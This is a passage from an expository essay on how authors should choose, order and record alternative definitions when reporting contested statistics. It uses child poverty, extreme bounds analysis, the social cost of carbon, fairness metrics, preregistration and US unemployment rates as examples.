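People who could answer but belong to no organized group are also easy to miss. The campaigners who objected to Britain's inflation figures got a response, but Thoma notes that such campaigns don't always succeed. Thoma would prefer statistics offices to look for neglected values themselves. An open consultation mostly attracts people who already know about the issue and have time to reply. A random sample reaches more of the others, but it may include only a few people from a small minority, so researchers may need to recruit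 more of them.

When the people affected can't speak for themselves, an author can ask someone else to propose a definition on their behalf and reserve a place for it among the reported alternatives. In a study of child poverty, a parent, a teacher and a children's charity may disagree about what a poor child lacks, so the author should name the representative and explain the choice. The author should also ask the children if they are old enough to answer.

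## Covering the full range of conclusions

Authors can also choose definitions by the results they give, regardless of who has published or believes in them. Under the coverage criterion, authors should report the lowest and highest results that any candidate definition gives, and something in between. They then can't hide an unwelcome answer by leaving out the definition that produces it. If a reader's own definition was a candidate but isn't in the report, the reader still knows that its result lies within that range.

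### Picking a set that covers the range

In the child poverty example, the five candidates gave changes of −4 (A), −3 (B), −2 (C), 0 (D) and +1 (E) percentage points. The simplest rule is to report the lowest, middle and highest results:

1. Calculate the result under every candidate definition.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
3. Report the two at the ends and the one in the middle. With an even number of candidates, there are two middle results, so decide in advance which to use.

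This gives A, C and E. The rule is easy to explain, but it can leave large gaps. Suppose seven definitions gave −10, −6, −5, 0, 0, +1 and +1. An author would report −10, 0 and +1, and readers would not learn that two other definitions gave falls of 5 and 6 points. Near-copies can also shift the middle result, just as they shifted the median in the earlier table.

A second rule is to choose the set that leaves no candidate far from a reported one. Computer scientists call this the k-center problem.

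1. Decide how many definitions to report, and list every possible set of that size.
2. For each set, measure how far each candidate's result is from the nearest reported result.
3. Write down the largest of these gaps.
4. Choose the set whose largest gap is smallest.

For the seven definitions, an author could report −10, −5 and 0. Every result would then be within 1 point of a reported one, whereas the first rule left a gap of 5 points. Adding another definition with the same result as an existing one doesn't matter here, because it creates no new gap.

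However, this rule can leave out the ends of the range. If the author can report only two of the five poverty definitions, choosing B and D leaves every candidate within 1 point of a reported result, while choosing A and E leaves C 2 points away. But readers who saw only B and D would not learn that poverty rose under E. Reporting B and E also leaves every candidate within 1 point and includes the rise, so the author needs at least a tie-breaker.

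A compromise is to report the lowest and highest results first and then keep adding whichever candidate is furthest from everything already reported. For the five poverty definitions, this gives A, E and then C. For the seven, it gives −10, +1 and −5, again with no gap above 1 point.

The largest gap left by the compromise is at most twice the largest gap left by the best set of the same size. Suppose an author reports three results and leaves out a candidate that is 4 points from the nearest of them. Because the author always added the furthest candidate, the three reported results are also at least 4 points from one another, so all four are at least 4 points apart. Whichever three results the author reported, two of these four would share the same nearest reported result, and one of those two would be at least 2 points from it. A gap up to twice as large seems acceptable in exchange for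 always showing both ends.

All of these rules apply only to findings that are a single number. If a study measures both child poverty and school attendance, the author has to either apply the rule to each separately or make another value judgment about how many points of attendance matter as much as one point of poverty.

### Extreme bounds in econometrics

Economists have used ranges to guard against selective reporting since the 1980s. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that economists fit many statistical models, perhaps thousands, and publish the ones they like. He wanted them to report how much their conclusions vary with their assumptions, and called a conclusion fragile if minor changes to the assumptions could reverse it.

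Leamer's example is whether the death penalty deters murder, using data from 44 US states in 1950. A regression with all the available variables suggested that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables mattered. The "right winger" was sure only about the punishment variables, such as the chance of conviction. The "bleeding heart" thought poverty caused murder and was sure only about the economic ones. For each, Leamer calculated the lowest and highest estimates that the researcher could get by manipulating the variables they doubted:

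| Viewpoint | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | −28.66 | +1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | −25.59 | +12.37 |
| Crime of passion | −17.32 | +4.10 |

The numbers are the change in murders per execution. The first two researchers could conclude that executions deter murder, but the other three could not rule out that executions encourage it. Leamer decided that any conclusion from these data was too fragile to believe.

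Economists call this method extreme bounds analysis. Ericsson, in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, gives a formula for the bounds that needs only two regressions, one with all the doubtful variables and one with none:

(b₁ + b₀)/2 ± ½ √( [s₁² − (v₁/v₀) · s₀²] · q · F )

Here b₁ is the estimated effect with all the doubtful variables included, s₁ is its standard error and v₁ is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. A subscript zero marks the same quantities for the regression without the doubtful variables. There are q doubtful variables, and F is the usual statistic for testing whether a researcher can drop them all. The bounds cover every weighted combination of the doubtful variables, as well as including or excluding each one. The result is fragile if the interval between the bounds includes zero.

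In one of Ericsson's examples, a correct result fails this test. Suppose the true effect of x is 1, the only doubtful variable has an effect of −3, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. A researcher will estimate the effect of x as about 1 with the doubtful variable included, and about 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5 without it. With 100 observations, the part in square brackets is about 0.0033 and F is about 675, so the square root is 1.5. The bounds are 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to 1. They include zero, even though the estimate from the full regression is more than eight times its standard error.

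A narrow range shows that the models give similar results, but not that any of them is right. If every model omits an important variable correlated with x, the bounds may be very narrow and still be in the wrong place.

### One regression with a veto

The best-known application is to economic growth. Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, tested whether earlier findings about why some countries grow faster than others would hold after small changes in the models. According to Minier's *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions*, they kept four variables in every regression (investment, initial income, secondary school enrollment and population growth), added the variable under test, and tried all combinations of up to three others. The upper bound was the highest estimate plus two standard errors, and the lower bound was the lowest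 estimate minus two. Investment, initial income and school enrollment passed, but none of more than 30 other variables did.

Some economists concluded that they could learn nothing about growth from such regressions. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, thought the test was too strict, because with enough regressions at least one is almost bound to change the sign of the estimate. To show this, he tested 59 variables, running 30,856 regressions for each, and all but one failed. The exception was the share of a country's population that was Confucian, which is zero for most countries and mainly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

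When Sala-i-Martin tested initial income, it too was labeled "non-robust," although it was statistically significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions. The number of political assassinations got the same label but was significant in only 0.02 percent of its regressions.

Sala-i-Martin instead looked at the whole distribution of estimates. For each variable, he calculated the share of the distribution on one side of zero in each regression, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to regressions that fit the data better. The average share was at least 95 percent for 21 of the 59 variables. Four of these, including war and revolutions, fell below 95 percent when every regression counted equally.

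Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, summed up the objection to extreme bounds by saying that any one regression "carries a veto", however badly it fits. Using their own averaging method, they found that 18 of 67 variables were robustly related to growth. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, thought that even averaging was unnecessary, and that researchers should start with a single model containing all the variables and simplify it.

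McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, argued that extreme bounds analysis is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. Leamer's own table supports them, since the same data give solid or fragile results depending on which variables the researcher doubts. The results also depend on features that all the models share. When Minier repeated Levine and Renelt's test but let the effect of each variable change with its level, government spending, income taxes and trade became robust.

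### When values vary instead of models

These economists were all varying models. Some of their conflicting estimates must be wrong, so researchers can discard models that fit badly or give them less weight. The five poverty results can all be right, because their definitions reflect different value judgments.

Sala-i-Martin's alternative doesn't carry over to definitions because an author has no measure of fit to use as a weight. Weighting definitions by how many people hold them would produce a number that mixed poverty with public opinion and might not match anyone's idea of poverty.

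The complaint about vetoes is also much weaker here. In a growth regression, one bad model can discredit a good finding, but in the poverty study, the rise under definition E casts no doubt on the fall under definition A. It rightly refutes only the claim that poverty fell under every definition.

A wide range also calls for a different response from Leamer's, which would be to suspend judgment or work harder to narrow the assumptions. Someone who accepts definition A has learned that poverty fell by 4 points, even if other definitions give very different results. The overall conclusion depends on the definition, but calling the result under definition A fragile would be misleading.

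Leamer pointed out that researchers still have to decide which assumptions are worth reporting, and this applies to both cases. They can decide by anticipating their readers' opinions or by recommending their own, and Leamer advised them to do both.

### The US social cost of carbon

The US government has used something close to the coverage criterion for a value judgment with large consequences in estimating the social cost of carbon. The social cost of carbon is the estimated economic harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), federal agencies had used such estimates in their analyses since 2008.

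Much of the harm from a ton emitted today will come decades or centuries from now, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, as Stern's and Nordhaus's conclusions did.

In 2010 a working group from several federal agencies chose discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent to span what it considered a plausible range. The 3 percent rate roughly matched the long-run return on government bonds. The 5 percent rate allowed for the possibility that climate damage would be worst when the economy was doing well. The 2.5 percent rate reflected uncertainty about future interest rates and the ethical objection that higher rates neglect future generations. The group added a fourth value, $65, which used the 3 percent rate but assumed unexpectedly severe damage.

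In 2021 the Biden administration published interim values with the same three rates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced those rates in 2023 with 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent. Its main reason was that inflation-adjusted returns on government bonds had fallen, from an average of about 3 percent over the three decades before 2003 to about 2 percent from 1991 to 2020.

| Published | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
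|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (ton emitted in 2010, 2007 dollars) | $5 (at 5%) | $21 (at 3%) | $35 (at 2.5%) |
| 2021 (ton emitted in 2020, 2020 dollars) | $14 (at 5%) | $51 (at 3%) | $76 (at 2.5%) |
| 2023 (ton emitted in 2020, 2020 dollars) | $120 (at 2.5%) | $190 (at 2%) | $340 (at 1.5%) |

The last two rows are for the same ton of carbon dioxide, in the same dollars, but their ranges don't overlap. The 2.5 percent rate gave the highest of the three values in 2021 and the lowest in 2023.

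New climate and damage models explain part of the increase. At 2.5 percent, the estimate rose from $76 to $120, a factor of about 1.6. The middle value rose from $51 to $190, a factor of about 3.7. Dividing the second factor by the first suggests that lowering the middle rate from 3 to 2 percent multiplied the value by about 2.4. This split is rough because the EPA also began to let the rate vary with economic growth.

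A different set of discount rates could have changed the EPA's middle value even with the same models. If the EPA had reported rates of 2, 2.5 and 3 percent in 2023, its middle value would have been $120. This matters because people tend to quote the middle of a range. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* gives the range under Presidents Obama and Biden as $42 to $190 a ton. Both numbers are middle values ($42 is the $51 figure in 2007 dollars), so the article leaves out the lowest and highest values.

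The 2010 range also left out Stern's 1.4 percent rate and Nordhaus's 6 percent rate. The 2023 range almost reached Stern's rate and moved further from Nordhaus's. The EPA justified its new middle rate largely with market returns, the kind of argument that Stern had rejected when Nordhaus made it.

Neither set varied every important value judgment. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, which gave about $1 to $7 a ton. The estimates in the table count damage worldwide, so a reader who thought the government should consider only Americans would find no matching estimate at any discount rate.

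Since 2025 the second Trump administration has largely stopped using the estimate. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it. Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025) reported that the memo revoked the $190 figure and that its author, Jeffrey Clark, expected agencies to have "zero to none" occasions to use the metric.

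A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out climate damage gives the same total as one that values it at zero, and zero is below every value in the table. Administration officials said in 2026 that ending greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure includes none of the limits' benefits. Ending the limits could cost billions, according to one of the EPA's own calculations.

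The EPA has also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, although it still counts what compliance costs industry. According to Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules*, the agency said the old estimates gave a false sense of precision. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, replied that the agency could publish a range, as it had before. Goffman's answer seems better, because uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to show several values rather than leave it out of the total.

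### Definitions that nobody holds

A definition that nobody believes in can still give the most extreme result. Suppose a sixth candidate definition in the poverty study counts children as poor if their family can't afford two holidays abroad each year, and poverty falls by 7 points under it. An author who has room for three results and chooses the two extremes first would now report −7, −3 and +1. This would leave out Definition A, although 60 of the 100 studies in the earlier example used it.

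Screening the candidates should remove anything this silly, but less obvious cases may survive. Leamer's bounds have a similar weakness. The right winger reaches −22.56 only by combining the doubtful variables in one particular way, which no real researcher may have had a reason to choose. Authors can reduce the problem by naming someone who defends each definition at the ends of the range, and they should tell readers if they can't find anyone.

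### Choosing after seeing the results

An author has to calculate the results before applying the coverage criterion, and is most tempted to choose a convenient definition after seeing them. The best protection is to publish the candidate definitions and the exact selection rule before calculating anything, so that the results determine which definitions are reported. The author could still have guessed some of the results while drawing up the list, so someone else should be able to add to it.

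Even an honest author may end up reporting a different set of definitions each year. If the next survey shows no change under A and a large fall under D, the definitions at the ends of the range will be different, and readers won't be able to follow a trend. For a regular series, it is probably better to keep the first year's definitions and add a new one when its result falls well outside the range of theirs.

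Choosing the extremes also exaggerates disagreement when the results come from samples. Suppose poverty really fell by 2 points under all five definitions, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 1 point. On average, chance alone would put the largest and smallest estimated falls about 2.3 points apart. The gap would usually be smaller in practice, because estimates based on the same families tend to err in the same direction. Authors should still give a margin of error for each result, so that readers can tell whether the definitions really disagree.

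### Agreement that readers never see

An author may also omit a definition because its result is not unusual. Suppose a group of families defines a child as poor if the household regularly has to choose between heating and food. Suppose also that poverty falls by 2 points under this definition, as it does under C, the fixed basket of goods. An author who looks only at the numbers will treat the families' definition as a duplicate of C and leave it out.

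Readers would then miss that the families and the economists who prefer C agree about the benefit. This agreement is useful to a government that needs both groups' support, and it can exist even when the full range is wide. If 20 very different definitions show a fall of about 3 points and one shows a rise, reporting three evenly spaced results will make opinion look much more divided than it is.

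Authors can fix this with little extra work by listing, beside each reported result, the other candidates that give nearly the same result. Leamer similarly recommended reporting when a whole set of assumptions leads to essentially the same conclusion. In the poverty study, the line for C would show that poverty fell by 2 points, and by the same amount under the families' definition.

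## Settling conflicts between the criteria and recording the choice

The three criteria often call for different definitions, and an author with room for only a few can't always satisfy all three. Adding one more definition sometimes resolves the conflict. Readers also need some assurance that the author didn't choose the definitions to suit the results.

### Choosing three definitions

Suppose the researchers in the child poverty example can report three of their five definitions. Poverty fell by 4 points under A and 3 under B (the two income lines), fell by 2 under C (the basket of goods), did not change under D (going without things) and rose by 1 under E (the child's own report). This time, 45 of 100 earlier studies used A, 30 used B, 20 used C, five used D and none used E.

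The researchers also ask a panel of 12 people which definitions they approve. The five statisticians approve A, B and C, the four parents approve only D, and the three young people approve only E.

| Rule | Definitions reported |
|---|---|
| Most used in earlier studies | A, B, C |
| Most approvals on the panel | A, B, C |
| Lowest, middle and highest result | A, C, E |
| Most people covered | D, E and one of A, B or C |
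| Justified representation | D, at least one of A, B or C, and any other |

Whether the researchers choose by publication count or by plain voting, they end up with definitions A, B and C and can write that poverty "fell on every definition", even though seven of the 12 panel members approve none of the three.

Reporting the lowest, middle and highest results includes the rise under E but omits the parents' definition. The set that covers the most people has one definition for each group, so all 12 panel members approve at least one of its definitions.

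Under justified representation, the minimum standard from voting theory, any group of at least 12/3 = 4 people who agree on a definition has a claim. The statisticians and the parents qualify, but the three young people don't. The set must therefore include D and one of the statisticians' definitions, and the researchers can choose the last definition freely.

No set of three passes every test, because passing them all would require A, C, D and E. The best compromise is probably A, D and E, which shows both ends of the range and includes at least one definition that suits each panel member. The researchers can add in one sentence that poverty fell by 3 points under B and 2 under C. The main objection is that only half of the earlier studies used A, D or E, while 95 of the 100 used A, B or C.

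### Adding a fourth definition

With four places, a group needs only 12/4 = 3 members to qualify, so the young people now qualify too. A, C, D and E satisfy justified representation and cover the whole panel. They include the lowest, middle and highest results, and they represent every school of thought in the literature if A and B count as one school. No other set of four does all this, because the range rule requires A, C and E, and the parents' claim requires D.

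Choosing by popularity alone would still favor A, B, C and D, which are the most used definitions and have the most approvals. The researchers would have to explain why they chose E, which no study used, over B, which 30 studies used. They could answer that B expresses much the same view of poverty as A, with a lower poverty line, while only E shows what children themselves report.

Reporting four definitions instead of three changes the finding a lot. Poverty fell under all three of A, B and C, but under only two of the four definitions A, C, D and E.

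The statisticians might complain that they deserve more places because they are the largest group. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) sets out a stricter standard, under which a group that agrees on two options can claim two places if it has at least twice as many members as it would need to claim one. With four places, that means six people. There are only five statisticians, so they fall short of this standard, but two of their definitions are chosen anyway.

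Another way to balance the groups is proportional approval voting. Each person gives a set one point for the first definition in it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. A, C, D and E score 5 × 1.5 + 4 + 3 = 14.5 points, while A, B, C and D score about 13.2. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) showed that the highest-scoring set always satisfies justified representation. But A, B, D and E also score 14.5, so the researchers would still need the range rule to choose between B and C.

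All of this depends on who is on the panel. If a sixth statistician replaced one of the parents, only three parents would remain, one fewer than the four needed when there are three places, so A, B and C would satisfy justified representation. The researchers should therefore choose the panel before they know anyone's views, and explain how they chose it.

### A workable order

Authors can make the decisions in this order:

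1. Decide who will use the result and what for.
2. Exclude near-copies, bad measures and morally unacceptable definitions.
3. Ask the people affected, and give each large enough group a place.
4. Calculate the results, and add the lowest, middle and highest if they are missing.
5. Check that readers can cope with the number of definitions.

The purpose comes first because it affects what belongs on the list. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, point out that researchers run many analyses of the same data for different reasons. Someone criticizing a study can include any analysis its authors might plausibly have done, while someone trying to answer a question should include only analyses that address it. Similarly, a ministry that has promised to reduce the number of children below a particular income line may need only A, but one deciding whether to keep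 the benefit needs to know whether children still go without warm clothes.

Exclusions come before the range check because a bad candidate can produce an extreme result. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examines three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only the models that fit a defensible causal explanation. One finding still looked fragile. In another case, the instability came from models that had no such explanation. In the third, the re-examination reversed the original conclusion that the finding was fragile.

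There is a good case for checking the range before consulting anyone, as Alexandrova's rules require. Consultations take time and money, and a panel would have little to decide if poverty fell by about 3 points under all five definitions. But researchers who left D off the list could skip the consultation. To prevent this, they could ask the people affected to suggest definitions at the start. A colleague could then calculate the results and reveal only whether they differ by more than an agreed amount. If they did, the panel would meet without knowing which definitions favored the benefit.

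Leaving the size until last also lets authors shut people out by shortening the list. With two places, a group on this panel needs six members to get one, and none is that large. Authors should therefore set a maximum in step 1 and use step 5 only to check whether a shorter list would pass the same tests.

The maximum number of definitions to report is hard to set. According to Rohrer and colleagues, the paper that introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 presented between 120 and 210 analyses and predicted that most later multiverses would be smaller. Some have since included billions of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues worry that readers can't make sense of hundreds or thousands of unstructured results, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives can hide meaningful effects. A list of definitions should probably be much shorter, because readers have to understand each one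 and decide whether they agree with it. Four or five seems reasonable for a summary, with the others in an appendix.

### Fairness hacking

Choosing a definition after seeing the results makes selective reporting possible. In machine learning, for example, there are many ways to define whether an algorithm treats groups fairly. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how a developer can calculate many fairness measures and report only the flattering ones.

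Their example of the problem is COMPAS, a program that helps US courts decide whether defendants awaiting trial are too dangerous to release. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

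Both can be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group X reoffend, compared with 30 of 100 in group Y. In both groups, 70 percent of those rated high-risk reoffend, and 20 percent of those rated low-risk do. The program must then rate 60 people in X and 20 in Y as high-risk. Of the people who don't reoffend, 18 of 50 in X (36 percent) are rated high-risk, compared with 6 of 70 in Y (9 percent). The program is fair by Northpointe's definition and unfair by ProPublica's.

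Meding and Hagendorff show how easily someone could choose a definition dishonestly, though they don't accuse either side of doing so. They trained a simple model on US survey data to predict how much medical care people would use, then compared its results for black and white people on 12 fairness measures. Four measures indicated bias against white people and eight against black people.

A developer can also keep the same measure but change which characteristics it tests. On one measure, the gap between the two racial groups was 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The data covered 134 characteristics, and testing that many will produce some gaps by chance. After a standard correction for this, the interval widened enough to include zero. A developer could misuse the correction by testing many irrelevant characteristics until a real gap looked like chance.

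Choosing the characteristics in advance largely solves that problem. No statistical correction can settle the choice among the 12 measures or among the five poverty definitions, because each may accurately answer a different question.

Meding and Hagendorff suggest reporting only the measures that researchers can justify, because the results can contradict one another. But they also say that showing every measure can reveal hidden moral assumptions, as long as researchers explain why they dismissed some. Researchers can get most of both benefits by discussing a few measures in the main text and listing the others with the reasons for dismissing them.

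### Committing to a rule in advance

Honest researchers can make biased choices too. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes the danger that researchers convince themselves the measures supporting their claims are the "right" ones. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated research plan before collecting or analyzing the data.

The evidence on preregistration is mixed, and most of it concerns hypotheses and statistical significance, not definitions. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from 314 economics articles reporting randomized trials. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. The 83 preregistered studies showed no less p-hacking than the others,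 but the 44 with a detailed analysis plan showed less, at least around the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the benefit might not last if journals made such plans compulsory.

Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uptake of Preregistration* that results in sports science fully supported the hypothesis in 45 percent of preregistered studies and 56 percent of others. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found a larger gap, with at least one significant result in 21 of 26 preregistered studies (81 percent) and 475 of 489 others (97 percent). These comparisons can't show that preregistration caused the differences, since more careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

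Many researchers also depart from their plans. Of the 134 preregistered sports science papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different hypothesis or none. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles and found that 52 percent of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and 57 percent added a new one. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2016 study of survey experiments in which about 70 percent of the articles did not report every outcome measured, an omission similar to dropping a definition.

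A vague plan, such as "We will report several established definitions of child poverty", is therefore unlikely to help much, because it would let the researchers choose almost any set. A useful plan would list the candidate definitions and the panel members, and specify the maximum number of definitions to report, the selection rule and a way to break ties.

A plan written only in words may still leave researchers some freedom in how they apply it. Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, shows that a written plan can't fully prevent p-hacking, even for a simple correlation, unless it includes the analysis code. The poverty researchers could register a short program that takes the results and the panel's votes and prints the set of definitions to report. They could test it on made-up data first.

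It also helps if outside experts check the plan, as they do for registered reports. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe an early version in parapsychology, where such reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

Preregistration is weakest when the data are already public. Researchers who use official poverty statistics could calculate all five results privately and then register a rule that gives the answer they want. A reader can't rule this out, so researchers should also publish what they left out and let other people challenge it.

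### Keeping a log

Researchers can keep track of alternative analyses with SMART, a free web tool introduced in *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* (Short, Inceler and colleagues, 2025). Users first record how they searched for options, for example by reviewing the literature or asking experts. They list every option before judging any, then mark each as defensible or indefensible and can add a reason. They can publish the record as a preregistration or alongside the article. Readers who think an option is missing can then see whether the researchers rejected it or never considered it.

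A log of definitions should also give the result under each rejected definition, so that readers can see whether leaving it out mattered. The poverty researchers' log might look like this:

| Definition left out | Reason | Change in child poverty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 59% of the median | Near-copy of A | −4 |
| Income below 50% of the median (B) | C gave the middle result and took the last place | −3 |
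| Family cannot afford two holidays abroad each year | Nobody defends it as a definition of poverty | −7 |

The researchers should write down their reasons for rejecting the near-copy and the holiday definition before they calculate anything. Their reason for leaving out B depends on the results, but it follows from a rule they chose beforehand. The log shows that the holiday definition would have extended the range from −4 to −7, so readers who consider that definition reasonable can take this into account.

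Authors might reasonably omit the result for a definition they rejected on moral grounds. For instance, publishing a result based on a definition of pain that discounts black patients' reports could give that definition some authority. Authors should still list the definition and their reason for rejecting it, because otherwise they could use moral objections to hide an inconvenient result.

### Letting opponents and readers add definitions

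A log can't include definitions that nobody thought of. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* points out that researchers can still add or leave out alternatives selectively, and proposes collecting alternatives from outsiders.

Critics who have no say in the original list may make their own. Rohrer and colleagues describe how Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a very large set of analyses on teenagers' well-being and technology use in 2019 and concluded that any link was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices. In 2022 Twenge's group ran its own large set on the same data and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. Readers had no agreed way to choose between the two sets.

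Researchers could avoid some of these disputes by inviting a known critic to add one definition before anyone sees the results. The critic's definition should pass the same exclusion tests as the others, and the critic should explain publicly why it is reasonable. One is usually enough, since adding either D or E to A, B and C would rule out the claim that poverty fell on every definition. Without a limit, the critic could fill the list with near-copies.

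The critic's definition should get its own place, beyond the maximum of four. If it took one of those places, only three would be left for the panel, a group would again need four members, and the young people would lose their claim. The researchers shouldn't choose the critic on their own, since they could pick a friendly one. A journal editor or a campaign group that opposes the benefit could choose instead.

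Outsiders can find a lot to question in a study without overturning its conclusion. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five independent researchers reanalyzed each of 100 published studies. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave nearly the same result as the original, but 74 percent reached the same conclusion and only 2 percent reached the opposite one. Alternative definitions may produce more disagreement than alternative analyses, because people can use different definitions to ask different questions.

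After publication, readers can add definitions themselves if the authors share their data and code. But published code can be hard to use. Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Code availability is not enough*, note that readers can't tell from a line of code that keeps only positive values whether the negative ones were errors or came from people the authors chose to exclude. They suggest publishing a plain-language record of each decision, the problem it solves and the reason for it. A reader can then list alternatives in a second file and have a language model turn them into code.

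They demonstrate this with the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The official index uses a geometric mean, which penalizes countries that do badly in one area. Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.65 in all three areas. An ordinary average ranks the uneven country higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, while a geometric mean ranks it lower, at about 0.62 to 0.65. A reader who disagrees with the official choice could request the ordinary average in one sentence. Zhang and Peng's example file adds two alternatives to the geometric mean and one to the official way of combining the education measures, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 versions of the index.

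Adding a definition later doesn't necessarily show that the original authors made a mistake. Linde and colleagues recommend describing the conditions under which a finding holds, weakens or reverses, rather than calling it wrong. If a reader adds E to a study that reported only A, the fair conclusion is that poverty fell by the income measure and rose by children's own reports.

### Incentives in advisory bodies

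Advisory bodies need stronger safeguards than individual authors because they decide what a government sees. Kurtulmuş, in *Science-Based Policymaking*, describes how scientists can steer policy without saying anything false. They can share only the studies that support a particular answer. They can also answer some relevant questions and keep quiet about others, which Kurtulmuş calls selective preservation of ignorance.

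Suppose a city wants to improve public health by building either parks or bike lanes. The health benefits are similar, but parks do more for the economy and bike lanes do more for the environment. Advisers who prefer bike lanes can accurately report the health and environmental benefits and omit the economic ones. Advisers on child poverty could likewise report accurate income figures and omit whether children go without things.

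Advisers may do this because they think one policy is better, want to correct what they see as the government's bias, or fear blame. Kurtulmuş argues that scientists who expect the public to hold them responsible will favor policies whose harms are hard to see. Ministers make this worse when they avoid blame by claiming to "follow the science".

Governments can distort the evidence too, by choosing the experts or the questions. A government that asks only about family income won't hear about definitions D and E, even if its advisers are honest and publish everything they write.

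One of the remedies Kurtulmuş considers is a set of fixed rules requiring advisers to always report certain kinds of evidence, such as the effects on different social groups. For child poverty, a rule might require at least one measure based on children's own reports. No one can foresee everything that will matter, so advisers should be free to add to the required list.

Opposition parties could also help choose the experts and put questions to them. This is like letting a critic add a definition, and it has similar risks. It takes time, and an uncooperative opposition might ask questions only to embarrass the government. Kurtulmuş thinks the benefits usually outweigh these risks.

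A second advisory body would make it harder for scientists to control the advice, but the public would have to decide which body to believe. Kurtulmuş prefers dissenting opinions like those of the US Supreme Court, in which members who disagree explain what the majority left out. If a poverty panel's majority chose definitions A, B and C, the parents could publish the result under D and explain why they think it matters.

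Advisers also need to look at how the choices made in separate studies combine. In Kurtulmuş's example, a city is deciding whether to improve its sea defenses, and its citizens want scientists to be moderately cautious. Climate scientists raise their best estimate of the chance of damage by 20 percent, from 15 to 18 percent. Economists also raise their estimate of the cost by 20 percent, from $125 million to $150 million. The expected damage rises from about $19 million to $27 million, an increase of 44 percent, so the combined advice is much more cautious than the citizens wanted. The effects of definitions can compound in the same way if a study of poverty and a study of the benefit's costs both use definitions that favor the benefit.

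Publishing everything about the process can make advisers afraid to give unpopular advice. Kurtulmuş would always publish the evidence, but thinks the advisers' names could stay confidential if the opposition has helped choose them. A poverty panel could publish how many statisticians, parents and young people took part, and how each group voted, without naming anyone.

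## Choosing the headline figure, the order and the labels

Once authors have chosen their definitions, they have to decide which result to report first, how to order the others and what to call each one. Many readers will see only the first number. The US government has made these decisions about unemployment for most of the past fifty years, and has changed several of them.

### Shiskin's seven unemployment rates

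The official US unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey that began in 1940. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the rate, counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available to take one and have actively looked for work in the past four weeks. The rate is their share of the labor force, which is everyone who is employed or unemployed.

Haugen (2009), in *Measures of Labor Underutilization from the Current Population Survey*, explains that the survey asks what people did because researchers in the 1930s had found it too subjective to ask whether they wanted work. So someone who badly wants a job but has given up looking is not counted as unemployed, and someone who works ten hours a week but wants forty is counted as employed. Critics have complained about both classifications for decades.

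Julius Shiskin, who ran the BLS in the 1970s, wrote that "no single way of measuring unemployment can satisfy all analytical or ideological interests". In 1976 he introduced seven rates, ordered from lowest to highest, under the title "Range of unemployment indicators reflecting value judgments about significance of unemployment".

| Rate | Who counts | Judgment behind it | 1993 average |
|---|---|---|---|
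| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | Serious hardship starts when savings or benefits run out | 2.4% |
| U-2 | People who lost their jobs | Losing a job is harder than quitting one or looking for a first one | 3.7% |
| U-3 | Unemployed people aged 25 and over (at first, heads of household) | Unemployment is worse when it hits a family's main earner | 5.6% |
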